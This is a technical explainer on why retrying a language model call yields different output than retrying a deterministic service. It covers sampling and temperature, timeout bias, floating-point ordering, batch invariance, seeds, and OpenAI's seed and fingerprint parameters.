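# Why retrying a language model call differs from retrying a deterministic service

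## What a retry assumes and what a model call does

A retry is a second attempt at an operation that failed or seemed to fail. Programs that call other programs over a network retry often, and with most services this is safe. A deterministic service always gives the same output for the same input, so a retry repeats the computation and returns the answer the first attempt would have returned. A large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) writes its reply by sampling from a probability distribution. Retrying a call to one produces a new reply, which can differ from the first in wording, in substance, or in what another program does as a result. The retry code looks much the same in both cases, so the difference is easy to miss.

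### Why programs retry

A client program sends a request to a server program and waits for a reply. Because networks lose messages, the client sets a timeout, a limit on how long it will wait. If no reply arrives in that time, the client can't determine whether the request never reached the server, the server did the work but the network lost the reply, or the server is still working. The easiest way to proceed is to send the request again.

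Retrying usually works because large systems seldom fail as a single unit, according to the Amazon Builders' Library guide *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*. Either a small share of requests fails, or requests fail only for a short while. The guide also warns that retries add load to a server that may already be failing from overload. If five services call one another in a chain and each tries three times, the database at the end can receive 243 times its normal load. Amazon's clients therefore wait longer after each failure (backoff) and add a random delay (jitter) so that they don't all retry at once.

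Jim Gray's *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985) is the classic account of why re-execution hides faults. Gray, who worked at Tandem Computers, a maker of fault-tolerant machines, conjectured that most faults in production software are transient. Testing and months of use have removed the bugs that fail every time, which he called Bohrbugs, and left mostly Heisenbugs, which are triggered by temporary conditions such as a full disk, a lost interrupt or a collision between two processes. A program that is reset and run again will probably succeed, because "the environment is slightly different". His one experiment used the error logs of the spooler (the program that queues print jobs) on several dozen systems. When a spooler process detected a fault, it stopped and a twin process retried the operation. One of the 132 software faults also stopped the twin.

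That ratio comes from one mature program from a single vendor, so it will not carry over to software in general. The mechanism is more useful. Gray pointed out that two processors executing the same instructions in lockstep give no protection against software bugs, because both will fail in the same way. A retry needs something to differ between the attempts. In his systems, the conditions around the computation differed, through timing, memory or a flaky device, while the correct answer stayed the same.

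Whether such a retry is safe depends on two properties, determinism and idempotence. Determinism is easy to test by replay. Khurdi (2026) did this in *No Task Fails Every Time* for the simulated company databases behind a test of AI agents. After the same sequence of actions, five fresh copies had byte-identical keys and identifiers, and only the clock timestamps differed. An operation is idempotent if performing it several times has the same effect as performing it once. Starting a virtual machine on Amazon's cloud is not naturally idempotent, since two requests start two machines. The client can therefore attach a token to the request, generally called an idempotency key, which the service uses to recognise a repeat and avoid acting twice.

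An operation can be deterministic without being safe to repeat, and the reverse is also true. "Add ten dollars to this account" is deterministic, but repeating it credits the account twice. Repeating a bare call to a language model changes nothing except the bill, even though the output varies.

Older systems could also recover a lost reply. The communication sessions that Gray described numbered their messages, so a server that received a duplicate request could resend the reply it had stored. A model server that stores no replies generates a new one instead.

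### How a model writes a reply

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The serving software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and feeds the result back into the model for the next step. The reply ends when the software picks a special end token.

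Suppose the text so far is "The parcel will arrive on" and, for simplicity, only three tokens are possible: "Monday" with probability 0.6, "Tuesday" with 0.3 and "Friday" with 0.1. One call may return "Monday" and the next "Tuesday" without an error in either call or any change to the model or input.

Temperature controls how random the choice of the next token is. It has the effect of raising each token's original probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescaling the results to sum to one. Temperatures below 1 sharpen the distribution, and temperatures above 1 flatten it. At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the software takes the most probable token.

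| Temperature | Monday | Tuesday | Friday | Chance that two calls agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.37 |

The last column is the sum of the squared probabilities for a single token. Most tokens in ordinary prose are far more predictable than a delivery day, but even if two calls agreed on each token 99% of the time, they would agree on all of a 500-token reply less than 1% of the time. Once the replies differ, they continue to diverge because every later token depends on the text before it. For example, a reply that began with Friday may go on to explain the delay.

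Most serving software also removes unlikely tokens before it picks one. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. According to *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026), three widely used packages, Hugging Face's library, vLLM and SGLang, apply temperature before these cutoffs by default. In the delivery example, with temperature 0.5 and p = 0.75, Monday alone then reaches the threshold, so it is always picked. If the software applies the cutoff first and temperature afterwards, Tuesday remains, with a probability of 0.2. Two calls therefore have the same settings only if the software also applies those settings in the same order.

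The length of a reply is also random. According to *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026), generation under top-k sampling stops only if the end token is among the k most probable tokens and the sampler picks it. Two calls with the same input can therefore take quite different amounts of time.

Resampling, or a redraw, means sending a model the same input again and getting a new output from its distribution, which can be exactly what a program needs. In the experiments of *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), small models acting as agents (programs in which a model chooses actions and calls outside tools) often repeated a tool call that had just failed. Clearing the failed attempt from the text before retrying did not help, and the agents used their whole budget repeating the same call. The paper attributes this to deterministic decoding and notes that sampling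 at a higher temperature would supply the missing variation. This is Gray's lockstep problem again, because deterministic token selection repeats the failure as the second processor does. Temperature zero should make every retry repeat the same output, though in practice outputs can still differ.

### Four different events called a retry

Engineers use "retry" for at least four situations, which differ in how much work the model has done by the time the second attempt starts.

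Sometimes a request fails before the model generates any output, because the server refuses the connection or rejects the request for exceeding the client's rate limit. The retry is then the model's first attempt at an answer, and it differs from a retry to a deterministic service only in that the answer was not fixed in advance.

Sometimes the model produces output but the client loses it, because the call times out or the stream breaks off partway. The retry then replaces an unread reply, which may have been complete, with another one. Code rarely distinguishes this case from a refused connection. The retry rule in *ClawEnvKit* (2026), a system that generates test environments for agents, is typical. It allows up to five retries, with the same growing random delay, for rate limits, server errors, connection errors and calls that exceed 120 seconds. A rate limit only delays the call, but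 a call cut off after 120 seconds may have been nearly finished.

A lost output can also change what an agent does next. Khurdi found such a retry in the agent test's model client and noted that the second attempt after a transport failure draws a fresh sample, so the run can take a different path. The client also did not log the individual attempts. Khurdi left the retry in place, arguing that one run still counts as one draw from the whole system, retries included. That is fair for measuring the system, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know why a particular run went the way it did.

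In the third situation, the output arrived but an automatic check, such as a parser that looks for valid JSON (a common structured data format), rejected it. How often this happens depends heavily on the model. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), which measures how well models produce random samples on request, discards malformed outputs and redraws up to five times. On its tasks about real-world quantities, Llama-3.2-1B needed at least one redraw on 68.6% of calls, and GPT-5.4 on none. A retry here needs to produce a different output, whereas after a lost reply the same one would do. A TinyFish newsletter relays a practitioner's version of this distinction, with the warning that confusing the two cases is a major source of duplicated side effects. Redrawing until an output passes also changes the distribution of outputs, because it selects among them.

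Retrying a failed request and redrawing an invalid reply are easy to confuse because one loop can handle both. The code in *Likert or Not* (2025), a study of relevance scoring, applies a single rule of up to three retries to the model call and the format check together. The harness (the program that runs the models) in *MathlibPR* (2026) handles them separately. It repeats a request up to three times after a transient failure. If a reply fails the check, the harness may send up to two "repair" requests that include the error message and the invalid reply. A repair request has a new input, so it is not strictly a redraw.

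Last, a program may restart a whole step or a whole run of an agent. This samples a new trajectory, the full sequence of model outputs, tool calls and tool results. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a benchmark in which two models play a strategy game against each other, the engine allows three attempts at a half-turn. If all three fail, it pauses the match and runs the same half-turn again from scratch. Khurdi found that the test software re-ran the entire task up to five times on any error, with a new random seed each time, and kept the last result. Khurdi called this "exactly hidden resampling" and disabled it because it would have replaced some of the runs the study was trying to count.

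### When a redraw is harmless

Retrying a model call does no statistical harm if the final answer has the same distribution it would have had without a failure and the failed attempt had no side effects. Three conditions together are enough to ensure this: the same model answers both times in the same configuration, whether the attempt failed did not depend on what the model was writing, and nothing acted on the lost output before the retry.

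A retry may use a different model or configuration from the first attempt, either deliberately or by accident. The loop-recovery method in *Beyond Input Understanding* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning in several languages, sets the repetition penalty (which makes words already used less likely) to 1.08 on the first attempt and 1.13 on every retry. This is a sensible way to escape a repetitive loop, but it means that retries come from a different distribution. Accidental changes are harder to see. *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026) reports that four failed trials were replaced using the same model name, but nobody could verify that the model version was the same. If a routing service connects the client to the model, an automatic fallback can send the retry to another company's servers. Khurdi pinned the provider and turned fallbacks off for this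 reason.

The condition on failure sounds like a technicality, but it is the one that ordinary timeouts violate. Let P(y) be the probability that the model writes reply y, let f(y) be the probability that the attempt fails when it does, and let F be the overall failure rate. A client that retries until a reply gets through receives y with probability

P(y) × (1 − f(y)) / (1 − F).

If every reply is equally likely to fail, f(y) equals F, the fraction cancels and the client receives y with probability P(y), as it should. Suppose instead that half of the replies beginning with Friday run long and miss the timeout, while the others never do. Then F is 0.05, and the share of replies beginning with Friday falls from 0.10 to about 0.053. The timeout causes this drop by favouring short replies, even though no check rejected the long ones.

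Amazon's engineers choose a timeout by picking an acceptable rate of false timeouts, say 0.1%, and setting the limit at the matching percentile of measured response times, so one healthy call in a thousand gets cut off. With an ordinary service those are mostly calls that reached a slow machine, but with a model many of them will be the calls with the longest replies.

*Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 255 human-written puzzles with a limit of 600 seconds per call. Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7 each exceeded the limit on 20 puzzles. Leaving out lost answers inflated both models' accuracy. After the team recovered 12 of them for Kimi and 26 for Grok by rerunning the calls, Kimi's accuracy dropped from 65.0% to 62.9% and Grok's from 55.0% to 50.6%. The timeouts had fallen on the puzzles that were hardest for each model. Retrying was clearly better than dropping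 the rows, because it kept those puzzles in the score. But if longer lines of reasoning on the same puzzle are more likely to time out, retrying cannot correct for that.

The evidence for that tendency is suggestive. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) gave Claude Haiku 5.5 about 1,200 simulated laboratory decisions in a mode that lets the model reason before it answers. They then applied a deadline of 2.1 seconds to the recorded answers, and about 45% met it. Scored by how much they improved on rejecting the sample, the punctual answers gained about 0.05 on average and the late ones about 0.25. Of the punctual answers, 96% contained no reasoning, whereas the late ones used a median of 225 reasoning tokens. Their system fell back on a preset action and never retried, and each decision got only one answer in this mode. As the paper notes, the data therefore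 cannot separate random variation between answers from the difficulty of the decision. Still, a client that kept retrying under that deadline would presumably end up with quick answers that involved little reasoning.

Timeouts cut off more long replies when the server is busy. In a second experiment, Barazandeh and colleagues ran a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on one graphics processor and raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56. The share of reasoned answers that met a 45-second limit fell from 79.2% to 1.4%. Direct answers, which were seven tokens long, all arrived in time at both loads. Given Amazon's warning about retries and overload, retrying after a burst of timeouts can lengthen the queue that caused them, while the time limit filters out the long replies.

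This kind of bias can occur without any failure. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes it in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own scored attempts. Short attempts finish first, so a trainer that takes attempts in order of arrival starts with a sample skewed toward short ones. The remedy was to generate several batches' worth of attempts before the first training step, which gave the long ones time to finish.

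The remaining condition is that nothing has acted on the lost output. The second answer may be a fair draw from the same distribution, but a program may already have carried out the first. This is a particular problem for tool calls. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tests whether an agent repeats a tool call that has timed out. It counts a retry as justified only if an idempotency key guarantees that a repeat is safe or there is proof that the first call never ran. It scores each decision across every hidden state consistent with the timeout, so a lucky guess earns no credit. Where the prompt left the guarantees vague, two of the models retried 17 to 27 percentage points less often when the option to retry was listed first. An idempotency key protects only against a repeat that carries the same key, and calling the model again can change the details from which a program builds that key.

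Even when all three conditions hold, a retry may not return the answer that was lost. If the lost reply was Monday, the new one will be Tuesday or Friday four times in ten. The retry is harmless only in the sense that the frequencies come out right over many calls. A customer who saw Monday before the connection dropped and now sees Friday doesn't know when the parcel is coming, even though both answers were drawn fairly from the same distribution.

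## One prompt sent a thousand times at temperature zero

At temperature zero, a retried call should return the same reply as the first. Horace He tested this for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025 by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, and letting each reply run to 1,000 tokens. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, he got 80 different replies, and the most common appeared 78 times. Two replies picked at random would therefore differ more than 90% of the time.

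All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens, up to "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Those 8 replies account for at most 8 of the 80 different texts, so at least 72 came from later differences among the other 992.

He then replaced some of the arithmetic routines in the server software and ran the test again. All 1,000 replies were identical. The model, prompt and temperature were unchanged, but the graphics processors (GPUs) now always added numbers in the same order.

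### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most fractional numbers in a floating-point format, which resembles scientific notation. Each number has a fixed count of significant digits and an exponent, and the hardware rounds the result of every addition to fit. He's example uses 0.1 and 10²⁰. In Python's format, neighbouring numbers near 10²⁰ are 16,384 apart, so adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ gives 10²⁰ again, and subtracting 10²⁰ then leaves 0. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

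The effect also occurs with less extreme numbers. He added eight numbers that sum to exactly zero (1, 0.01, 0.00001, 0.0000000001 and their negatives) in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

Serving software usually runs language models in shorter number formats than Python's to save memory and time. The common one, bfloat16, has 7 bits for the fraction, which gives 128 steps between one power of two and the next. Neighbouring values are therefore 1/128 (about 0.008) apart between 1 and 2, and 16/128 (0.125) apart between 16 and 32.

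Suppose a GPU adds 16, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 in bfloat16. If it adds them one at a time, 16 + 0.05 rounds back to 16 at each step, so the total is 16. If it adds them in pairs, the first pair gives 16 and the second gives 0.1. Their sum is 16.1, which rounds to 16.125, the nearest bfloat16 value. Real GPUs generally carry more digits while adding and round to bfloat16 at the end, which makes such differences smaller and rarer but doesn't eliminate them.

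### How a rounding difference changes a word

A model's scores for the most likely tokens often fall in the range where bfloat16 values are 0.125 apart. Under the softmax, a token that scores 0.125 higher than another is e^0.125, or about 1.133, times as probable.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the probabilities at the point where two temperature-zero answers to the same question diverged. In one answer, "know" had 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%, a ratio of 1.133. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%. The two words' scores were therefore one bfloat16 step apart in one run and tied in the other, and the chosen word changed. The serving program SGLang breaks ties by taking whichever token comes first in its vocabulary.

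The top two scores are rarely this close. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured the gap at 2.6 million positions in text from three small models. The median was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, and even a gap of 4 makes the top token about 55 times as probable as the runner-up. But about 1% of positions had a gap below 0.1. When they compared the same model on different types of GPU, where the rounding differences are larger than on a single machine, the median gap at the first token that differed was 0.125, which is again one step.

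They give a simple estimate of how often this matters. A token can flip only if rounding moves the gap by more than the gap itself, and only if it moves it in the right direction. If p is the chance of that for one token, the chance that a reply of L tokens changes somewhere is

1 − (1 − p)^L.

In their data, the chance that a gap is smaller than x is roughly 0.1x when x is small, and a typical shift between GPU types is about 0.063. The estimated chance that a given token changes is half of 0.1 × 0.063, or about 0.003. Over 100 tokens, the chance of a changed reply is 27%, and over 1,000 it is 96%. These estimates tend to be too high (the median ratio of predicted to measured rates was 1.5), but they explain why a model that nearly always has a clear top choice for the next word can still fail to repeat a page of text.

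Small gaps between the scores of the top two tokens are about evenly spread, so using more precise arithmetic to cut the rounding error tenfold also cuts the number of flips between those tokens about tenfold, but only exact agreement between runs brings it to zero.

Once one token differs, the two texts rarely converge again. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then again on a server handling six requests a second. The two versions of a reply usually matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch, the next matching stretch was close to zero tokens long for most requests. A small numerical change is likely to flip a token only when the top candidates are nearly tied, but nothing in the model limits how much the rest of the text can then differ.

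### Whether the timing of threads is to blame

A different order of addition can change the reply, but that doesn't explain why the order would differ between two identical calls. The popular explanation is that a GPU runs thousands of threads at once and the order depends on which finishes first. Yuan and colleagues give this explanation, writing the sum as a permutation of its terms "determined by thread scheduling". Horace He quotes a sentence from the same passage, without naming the paper, as an example of what he calls the "concurrency + floating point" hypothesis, which he argues is incomplete.

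His argument starts with how a GPU adds a list using many cores. With an instruction called an atomic add, each core can add its share to a common total as soon as it is ready. The hardware guarantees that every share is counted, but not the order, so two runs can give different totals. The hypothesis depends on this mechanism, but the kernels (small programs that run on the GPU) in a model's forward pass, the computation from input text to next-token scores, rarely use atomic adds. Often there are enough separate lists for each core to add one up by itself. Otherwise the kernel cuts the list into pieces and combines the partial sums in a fixed order.

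He backed this up with a test anyone with a GPU can repeat. He multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times in bfloat16, and every result matched the first bit for bit, even though the multiplication involves many threads and a lot of rounding.

A server that receives exactly the same set of requests in the same way will therefore return the same replies. But a user controls only one request in that set. Modern servers run many requests through the model together, one token at a time, and let new requests join and finished ones leave between steps, so the batch size depends on how busy the server is. According to He, replies vary at temperature zero mainly because changing load changes the batch size. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) agrees, noting that the computation can be deterministic for a given batch and still depend on which batch a request lands in. The missing property, which He calls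 batch invariance, is that a request's numerical result does not depend on which other requests, or how many, the server processes with it.

### How batch size changes the order

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a sum over a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d, on a GPU with two cores. If the row is alone in the batch, the kernel splits it to keep both cores busy and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch has four rows, each core can work on whole rows, and the kernel computes a + b + c + d from left to right. With the numbers used earlier, the row would total 16.125 alone and 16 in the batch of four, even though the other rows' values don't enter its sum.

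The same thing happens in three operations that occur in every layer of a typical model.

Normalisation rescales the list of numbers representing a token by the list's overall magnitude, so the kernel has to add up the entire list. Each core takes a whole token when the batch is large, but a fast kernel splits the lists across cores when the batch is small.

Matrix multiplication, which takes most of the computing time, consists of many long sums of products. For small batches, GPU libraries split each sum across cores and may also switch to hardware instructions that add in a different order. Horace He multiplied a single row by a 4,096-column matrix, then multiplied 2,048 rows at once and compared the results for the first row. The largest difference was 1,669. His inputs ran from −1,000 to 1,000, so positive and negative products of up to a million nearly cancelled, which magnified the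 error far beyond what a model would normally produce. Running the script again gave the same difference.

Attention, the operation that combines information from earlier tokens, depends on the batch and can also depend on how the server splits the text. The kernel sums over all the preceding tokens, and the split can change the order of the sum. In He's example, a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, with 80 tokens in its cache and 48 new ones. It needs five blocks if it processes the cached and new tokens separately (three and two), but four if it processes all 128 together.

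Servers often keep the processed form of recent prompts so that they can skip that work if the same prompt arrives again. A client that retries a lost call sends the same prompt again within seconds. The first attempt may compute the prompt from scratch and the second may reuse the cached part, so the two can add numbers in different orders even on an idle server. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* names this cache, along with batching, as a reason that SGLang's output varies at temperature zero. In one test, the SGLang team ran prompts cut from the same long text in random batches. For a prompt that began with 2,048 tokens of that text, 50 trials produced between 10 and 18 different outputs, depending on the attention kernel.

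### How well the evidence supports He

Yuan and colleagues found large effects when they ran four models at temperature zero under 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in bfloat16, the replies to more than 90% of 500 mathematics problems diverged at some point. Its accuracy on a harder 30-problem test had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the configurations. In a 32-bit format, the replies to only 2.2% of the 500 problems diverged.

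These results show that precision matters, but they don't distinguish between the two explanations. Each comparison changes the GPU type, the number of GPUs or the batch size, and any of those alters the order of addition even without a race between threads. Showing that timing was responsible would require different answers from repeated runs of a single configuration with identical batches.

Horace He's demonstration also has a gap. He got 1,000 identical replies after installing batch-invariant kernels, but replacing the kernels would also have removed any timing effects inside them. Only the repeated matrix multiplication rules those effects out directly, and it covers one operation.

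Two later sources fill most of this gap, because they keep ordinary kernels and control only the batches. According to vLLM's *Reproducibility* page, making the scheduling deterministic is enough for a fixed job with no outside users. Zhao and colleagues went further and tested a live batch. Their system, CoRun, keeps most standard kernels but always gives them a batch of the same size. They ran 32 prompts on each of three large models, first alone and then together, and got the same tokens and exactly the same probabilities. The replies were at most eight tokens long, far too short to detect divergence by comparing tokens, given that He's replies agreed for 102 tokens. Comparing exact probabilities is a much stricter test, so the short replies are a smaller problem.

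Thread timing still matters in some places. Cooper and colleagues describe atomic additions as the classic way to combine the pieces of a split matrix multiplication. vLLM's changes for deterministic output include replacing atomic additions in one step of LoRA, a method that customises a model with small extra matrices. He's claim is about the typical forward pass, where it holds up well. Someone who serves a customised model with unusual kernels may have both problems.

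The amount of variation that ordinary batching causes depends on the model and the task. Cooper and colleagues ran three models on four sets of problems, on one type of GPU at a time, changing only the random seed, which ought to have no effect at temperature zero. Between 6% and 25% of the repeated replies differed in ten of the twelve combinations, and none differed in the other two. The rate in He's test was far higher, but his model was much larger and his replies ran to 1,000 tokens.

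### Fixing the order, and what it costs

The fix is to make every kernel add the numbers for a given token in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. For normalisation, He kept each token's list on one core, which leaves some cores idle when the batch is small. For matrix multiplication, he compiled one configuration and used it for all sizes, which was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's own library.

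With a long text and a small batch, an attention kernel that doesn't split its sums is too slow. Kernels normally choose a number of pieces that keeps the GPU busy, so a text of 1,000 tokens might become four pieces of 250, and the number changes with the load. He fixed the size of the pieces and let the number vary, so the same text always becomes three pieces of 256 tokens and one of 232. His kernel also writes new tokens into the cache before it starts adding, so that cached and new tokens have the same layout.

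The standard version of vLLM took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 replies of around 100 tokens each with the smaller Qwen3-8B on one GPU. Horace He's first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel cut that to 42. He said he had put little effort into speed.

The SGLang team built on He's kernels and reported an average slowdown of 34.35% across two attention kernels, with individual results from 24% to 46%. A third kernel was 45% to 55% slower. LMSYS compares the 34% with a 61.5% slowdown for He's version, calculated from run times of 42 and 26 seconds. The two tests used different programs and workloads, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The team recommends deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

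Other groups have measured larger slowdowns, especially on busy servers and with large models. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode raised the median response time from 2.15 to 4.64 seconds at 12 requests a second. At 18 requests a second, the mode raised it from 2.84 to 10.6 seconds, because a slower server also builds up a longer queue. Zhao and colleagues found that the batch-invariant mode of vLLM 0.25.0 cut throughput by up to 74% on models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

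| Measured by | Program and workload | Time with deterministic mode, relative to normal |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | vLLM with He's kernels, 1,000 short replies | 2.1 times, later 1.6 |
| LMSYS | SGLang, 256 requests with replies of 1,024 to 8,192 tokens | 1.24 to 1.55 times |
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang, median response at 12 requests a second | 2.2 times |
| Zhao and colleagues | vLLM 0.25.0, 300 requests from a production trace | 3.4 times |

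Gond and colleagues also point out that a request for deterministic output slows down everyone who shares the server. Their test server generated 845 tokens a second with ten ordinary requests in progress, and 931 with an eleventh. If the eleventh request needed deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slow kernels and the rate dropped to about 415.

Their alternative, LLM-42, generates tokens with the fast kernels and checks them afterwards. At intervals it runs the latest part of a reply, typically 32 to 64 tokens, through the model again in a fixed-size batch, so the order of addition is always the same. If the tokens match, the server releases them. If not, it discards everything after the last match and continues from there. The server checks only requests that ask for determinism. In the test with eleven requests, the rate was 911 tokens a second.

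Researchers disagree about how often the server has to discard work. Gond and colleagues found that the server recomputed at most 11% of tokens with Llama-3.1-8B, even when every request was deterministic. In Zhao and colleagues' test, LLM-42 discarded 18% of its tokens with Qwen3-8B and 45% with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. They suspect that a tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different part, so that the two runs perform different computations. LLM-42 competes with their own system, but they say it is the better choice when few requests need determinism or when traffic rises and falls.

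CoRun processes each new prompt alone, then pads the group of replies in progress to a fixed size of 256. In the paper's tests, it was 15% to 324% faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. But padding wastes computation on a quiet server. With a single active request, CoRun was slower than the batch-invariant mode once the padded size exceeded 64, so it suits large offline jobs better than a chat service.

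In 2026, deterministic serving is available but not the default. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page still labels its deterministic mode a beta, and lists recent NVIDIA, AMD and Intel processors and a few dozen verified models, including DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's open models. An earlier version of the page covered only NVIDIA's two newest generations. vLLM's documentation used to state that a live server could not give reproducible results, because the arrival of requests is almost impossible to make deterministic. It now recommends batch invariance for reproducible results on a live server, because the arrival of other requests then no longer affects them.

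### What a seed fixes

Many serving programs accept a seed, a number that determines the sequence of random numbers the software will use. Using the same seed repeats that sequence but doesn't guarantee the same reply, though people often expect it to.

Above temperature zero, the software can pick a token by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and seeing where it falls among the probabilities. In the delivery example, a number below 0.6 means Monday, and one between 0.6 and 0.9 means Tuesday. A seed fixes the random number but has no effect on rounding. If the number is 0.58, the reply is Monday. But if rounding lowers Monday's score by one bfloat16 step of 0.125, Monday's probability drops from 0.60 to 0.57, and the same random number gives Tuesday.

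At temperature zero there is no random choice for a seed to fix. No seed would have reduced He's 80 texts to one.

Sharing a batch can also change the random numbers a request gets. If the software draws one sequence for the whole batch, each request's number depends on its position in the batch. The SGLang team therefore wrote a sampling function that derives the random numbers from the request's own seed, so that the same input and seed always give the same token. CoRun also ties the random sequence to the request instead of its position in the batch. vLLM's global seed defaults to 0, so a program that restarts and repeats its job from the beginning tends to repeat the same random choices.

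With batch-invariant kernels and a seed for each request, retrying a language model call is much like retrying a call to an ordinary service. If the connection drops after the model has written "Monday", sending the same prompt and seed again produces "Monday" again, though it has to be computed twice. A program that retries because the reply was malformed has to change the seed or the prompt first.

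### Different hardware and software

Batch invariance applies only to one kind of machine running one version of the software, and vLLM guarantees reproducible results only under those conditions. On another kind of machine, the same model and prompt run on different kernels, because GPU libraries choose kernels to suit the hardware. The circuits that multiply matrices also round their intermediate results in undocumented ways that differ between generations of NVIDIA GPU.

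Cooper and colleagues measured the consequences on three GPU types, the A100, L40S and H100. At temperature zero in bfloat16, between 31% and 100% of problems got different replies on at least one pair of GPUs, depending on the model and the task. Part of the variation comes from autotuning, in which software times several kernels on the machine it runs on and keeps the fastest. When they ran the same search on all three GPUs, it chose the same settings for only three of nine typical matrix sizes. Repeating the search on one GPU changed the choice for one of the nine, because the candidates were almost equally fast. Reinstalling the software on the same machine could therefore change the order of addition.

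Yuan and colleagues' remedy, LayerCast, stores the model in bfloat16 but computes in a 32-bit format. In Cooper and colleagues' tests, it left differences on at most 0.51% of problems, though the underlying numbers still differed almost everywhere. Cooper and colleagues' system, ReproFuse, fixes the order of addition and uses only instructions whose rounding an international standard specifies. Its matrix multiplications gave identical results on all three GPUs, and it ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. One reply still differed, because there was an exact tie at one token and ReproFuse does not control the attention kernel.

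Related work removes differences from other parts of the system. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* introduces kernels that produce bit-identical results however many GPUs share a model. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) makes the programs that train a model agree exactly with those that run it. The interest comes largely from reinforcement learning, where the training software assumes that it computes the same probabilities as the server that generated the model's attempts. In one of He's experiments, training collapsed partway through without a correction for the mismatch but went smoothly when the numbers were bit-identical.

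Some differences between machines come from the prompt rather than from arithmetic. Llama 3.2's prompt template, the text that the software wraps around a user's message, includes the current date. When Cooper and colleagues' test runs stretched over two calendar days, up to 37.6% of the prompts got different replies on different GPUs when the replies would otherwise have matched. This looked like a hardware fault until they held the date constant. A client that retries a call just after midnight can have the same problem, because the model receives a different prompt even though the client sent identical text.

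## The same request sent twice to a commercial API

Anyone who runs a model on their own server can install kernels that always add numbers in the same order. Most programs instead reach a model through a company's API, where customers can't choose the kernels and don't know what else is in the batch. They control only the settings they send with a request. Since 2023, providers have added settings for repeatable output and then withdrawn most of them.

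### A seed and a fingerprint

In November 2023 OpenAI added a seed parameter to its API, along with a response field called system_fingerprint, a short code that identifies the model weights, infrastructure and other configuration used to produce the response. According to OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), two calls with the same seed, request parameters and fingerprint would "mostly" return the same text. OpenAI expected to change the numerical configuration of its servers a few times a year, and customers would see a new fingerprint when it did.

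OpenAI's own demonstration shows how loose "mostly" was. It asked GPT-3.5 Turbo five times for a short news item about a journey to Mars, with a seed of 123 and a temperature of zero. All five responses had the same fingerprint, but only two had the same text. Four were identical for several sentences, until one continued with "NASA" and the other three with "scientists and engineers". The fifth capitalised "Rover" near the start, which turned its opening into a headline, and had 113 tokens, while the others had 72 to 81.

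OpenAI counted the seed as a success even though the replies still differed, because their average distance in meaning from the first reply fell from 0.114 without a seed to 0.045 with one. But the calls without a seed used a temperature of 0.7 and the calls with one used a lower temperature, which could account for the whole improvement.

Microsoft sells the same models through its Azure cloud, and its example is a better test because the temperature stays at 0.7 throughout. In Microsoft's *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)*, GPT-4o writes three versions of the story of how the universe began, each limited to 50 tokens. Without a seed, the three stories differ. With a seed of 42, two are identical and the third diverges after two sentences. The seed evidently has an effect, but three calls are too few to measure it. OpenAI described a small chance that matching calls would differ,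 whereas Microsoft calls variation "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint match, and warns that longer replies vary more. A small chance of a different token at each step would produce that pattern.

By November 2026 OpenAI had deprecated both the seed and the fingerprint, so they still existed but customers were meant to stop relying on them, according to *Create chat completion*, the reference page for the older of its two main text APIs. The page's sample response from GPT-6.2 Astra has no fingerprint. OpenAI recommends the newer Responses API for new projects, but a user who asked on OpenAI's forum *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* could find no way to set a seed in it. Agents that use GPT-6 Astra or the GPT-6.2 models need the newer API, because these models call tools only through it, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026).

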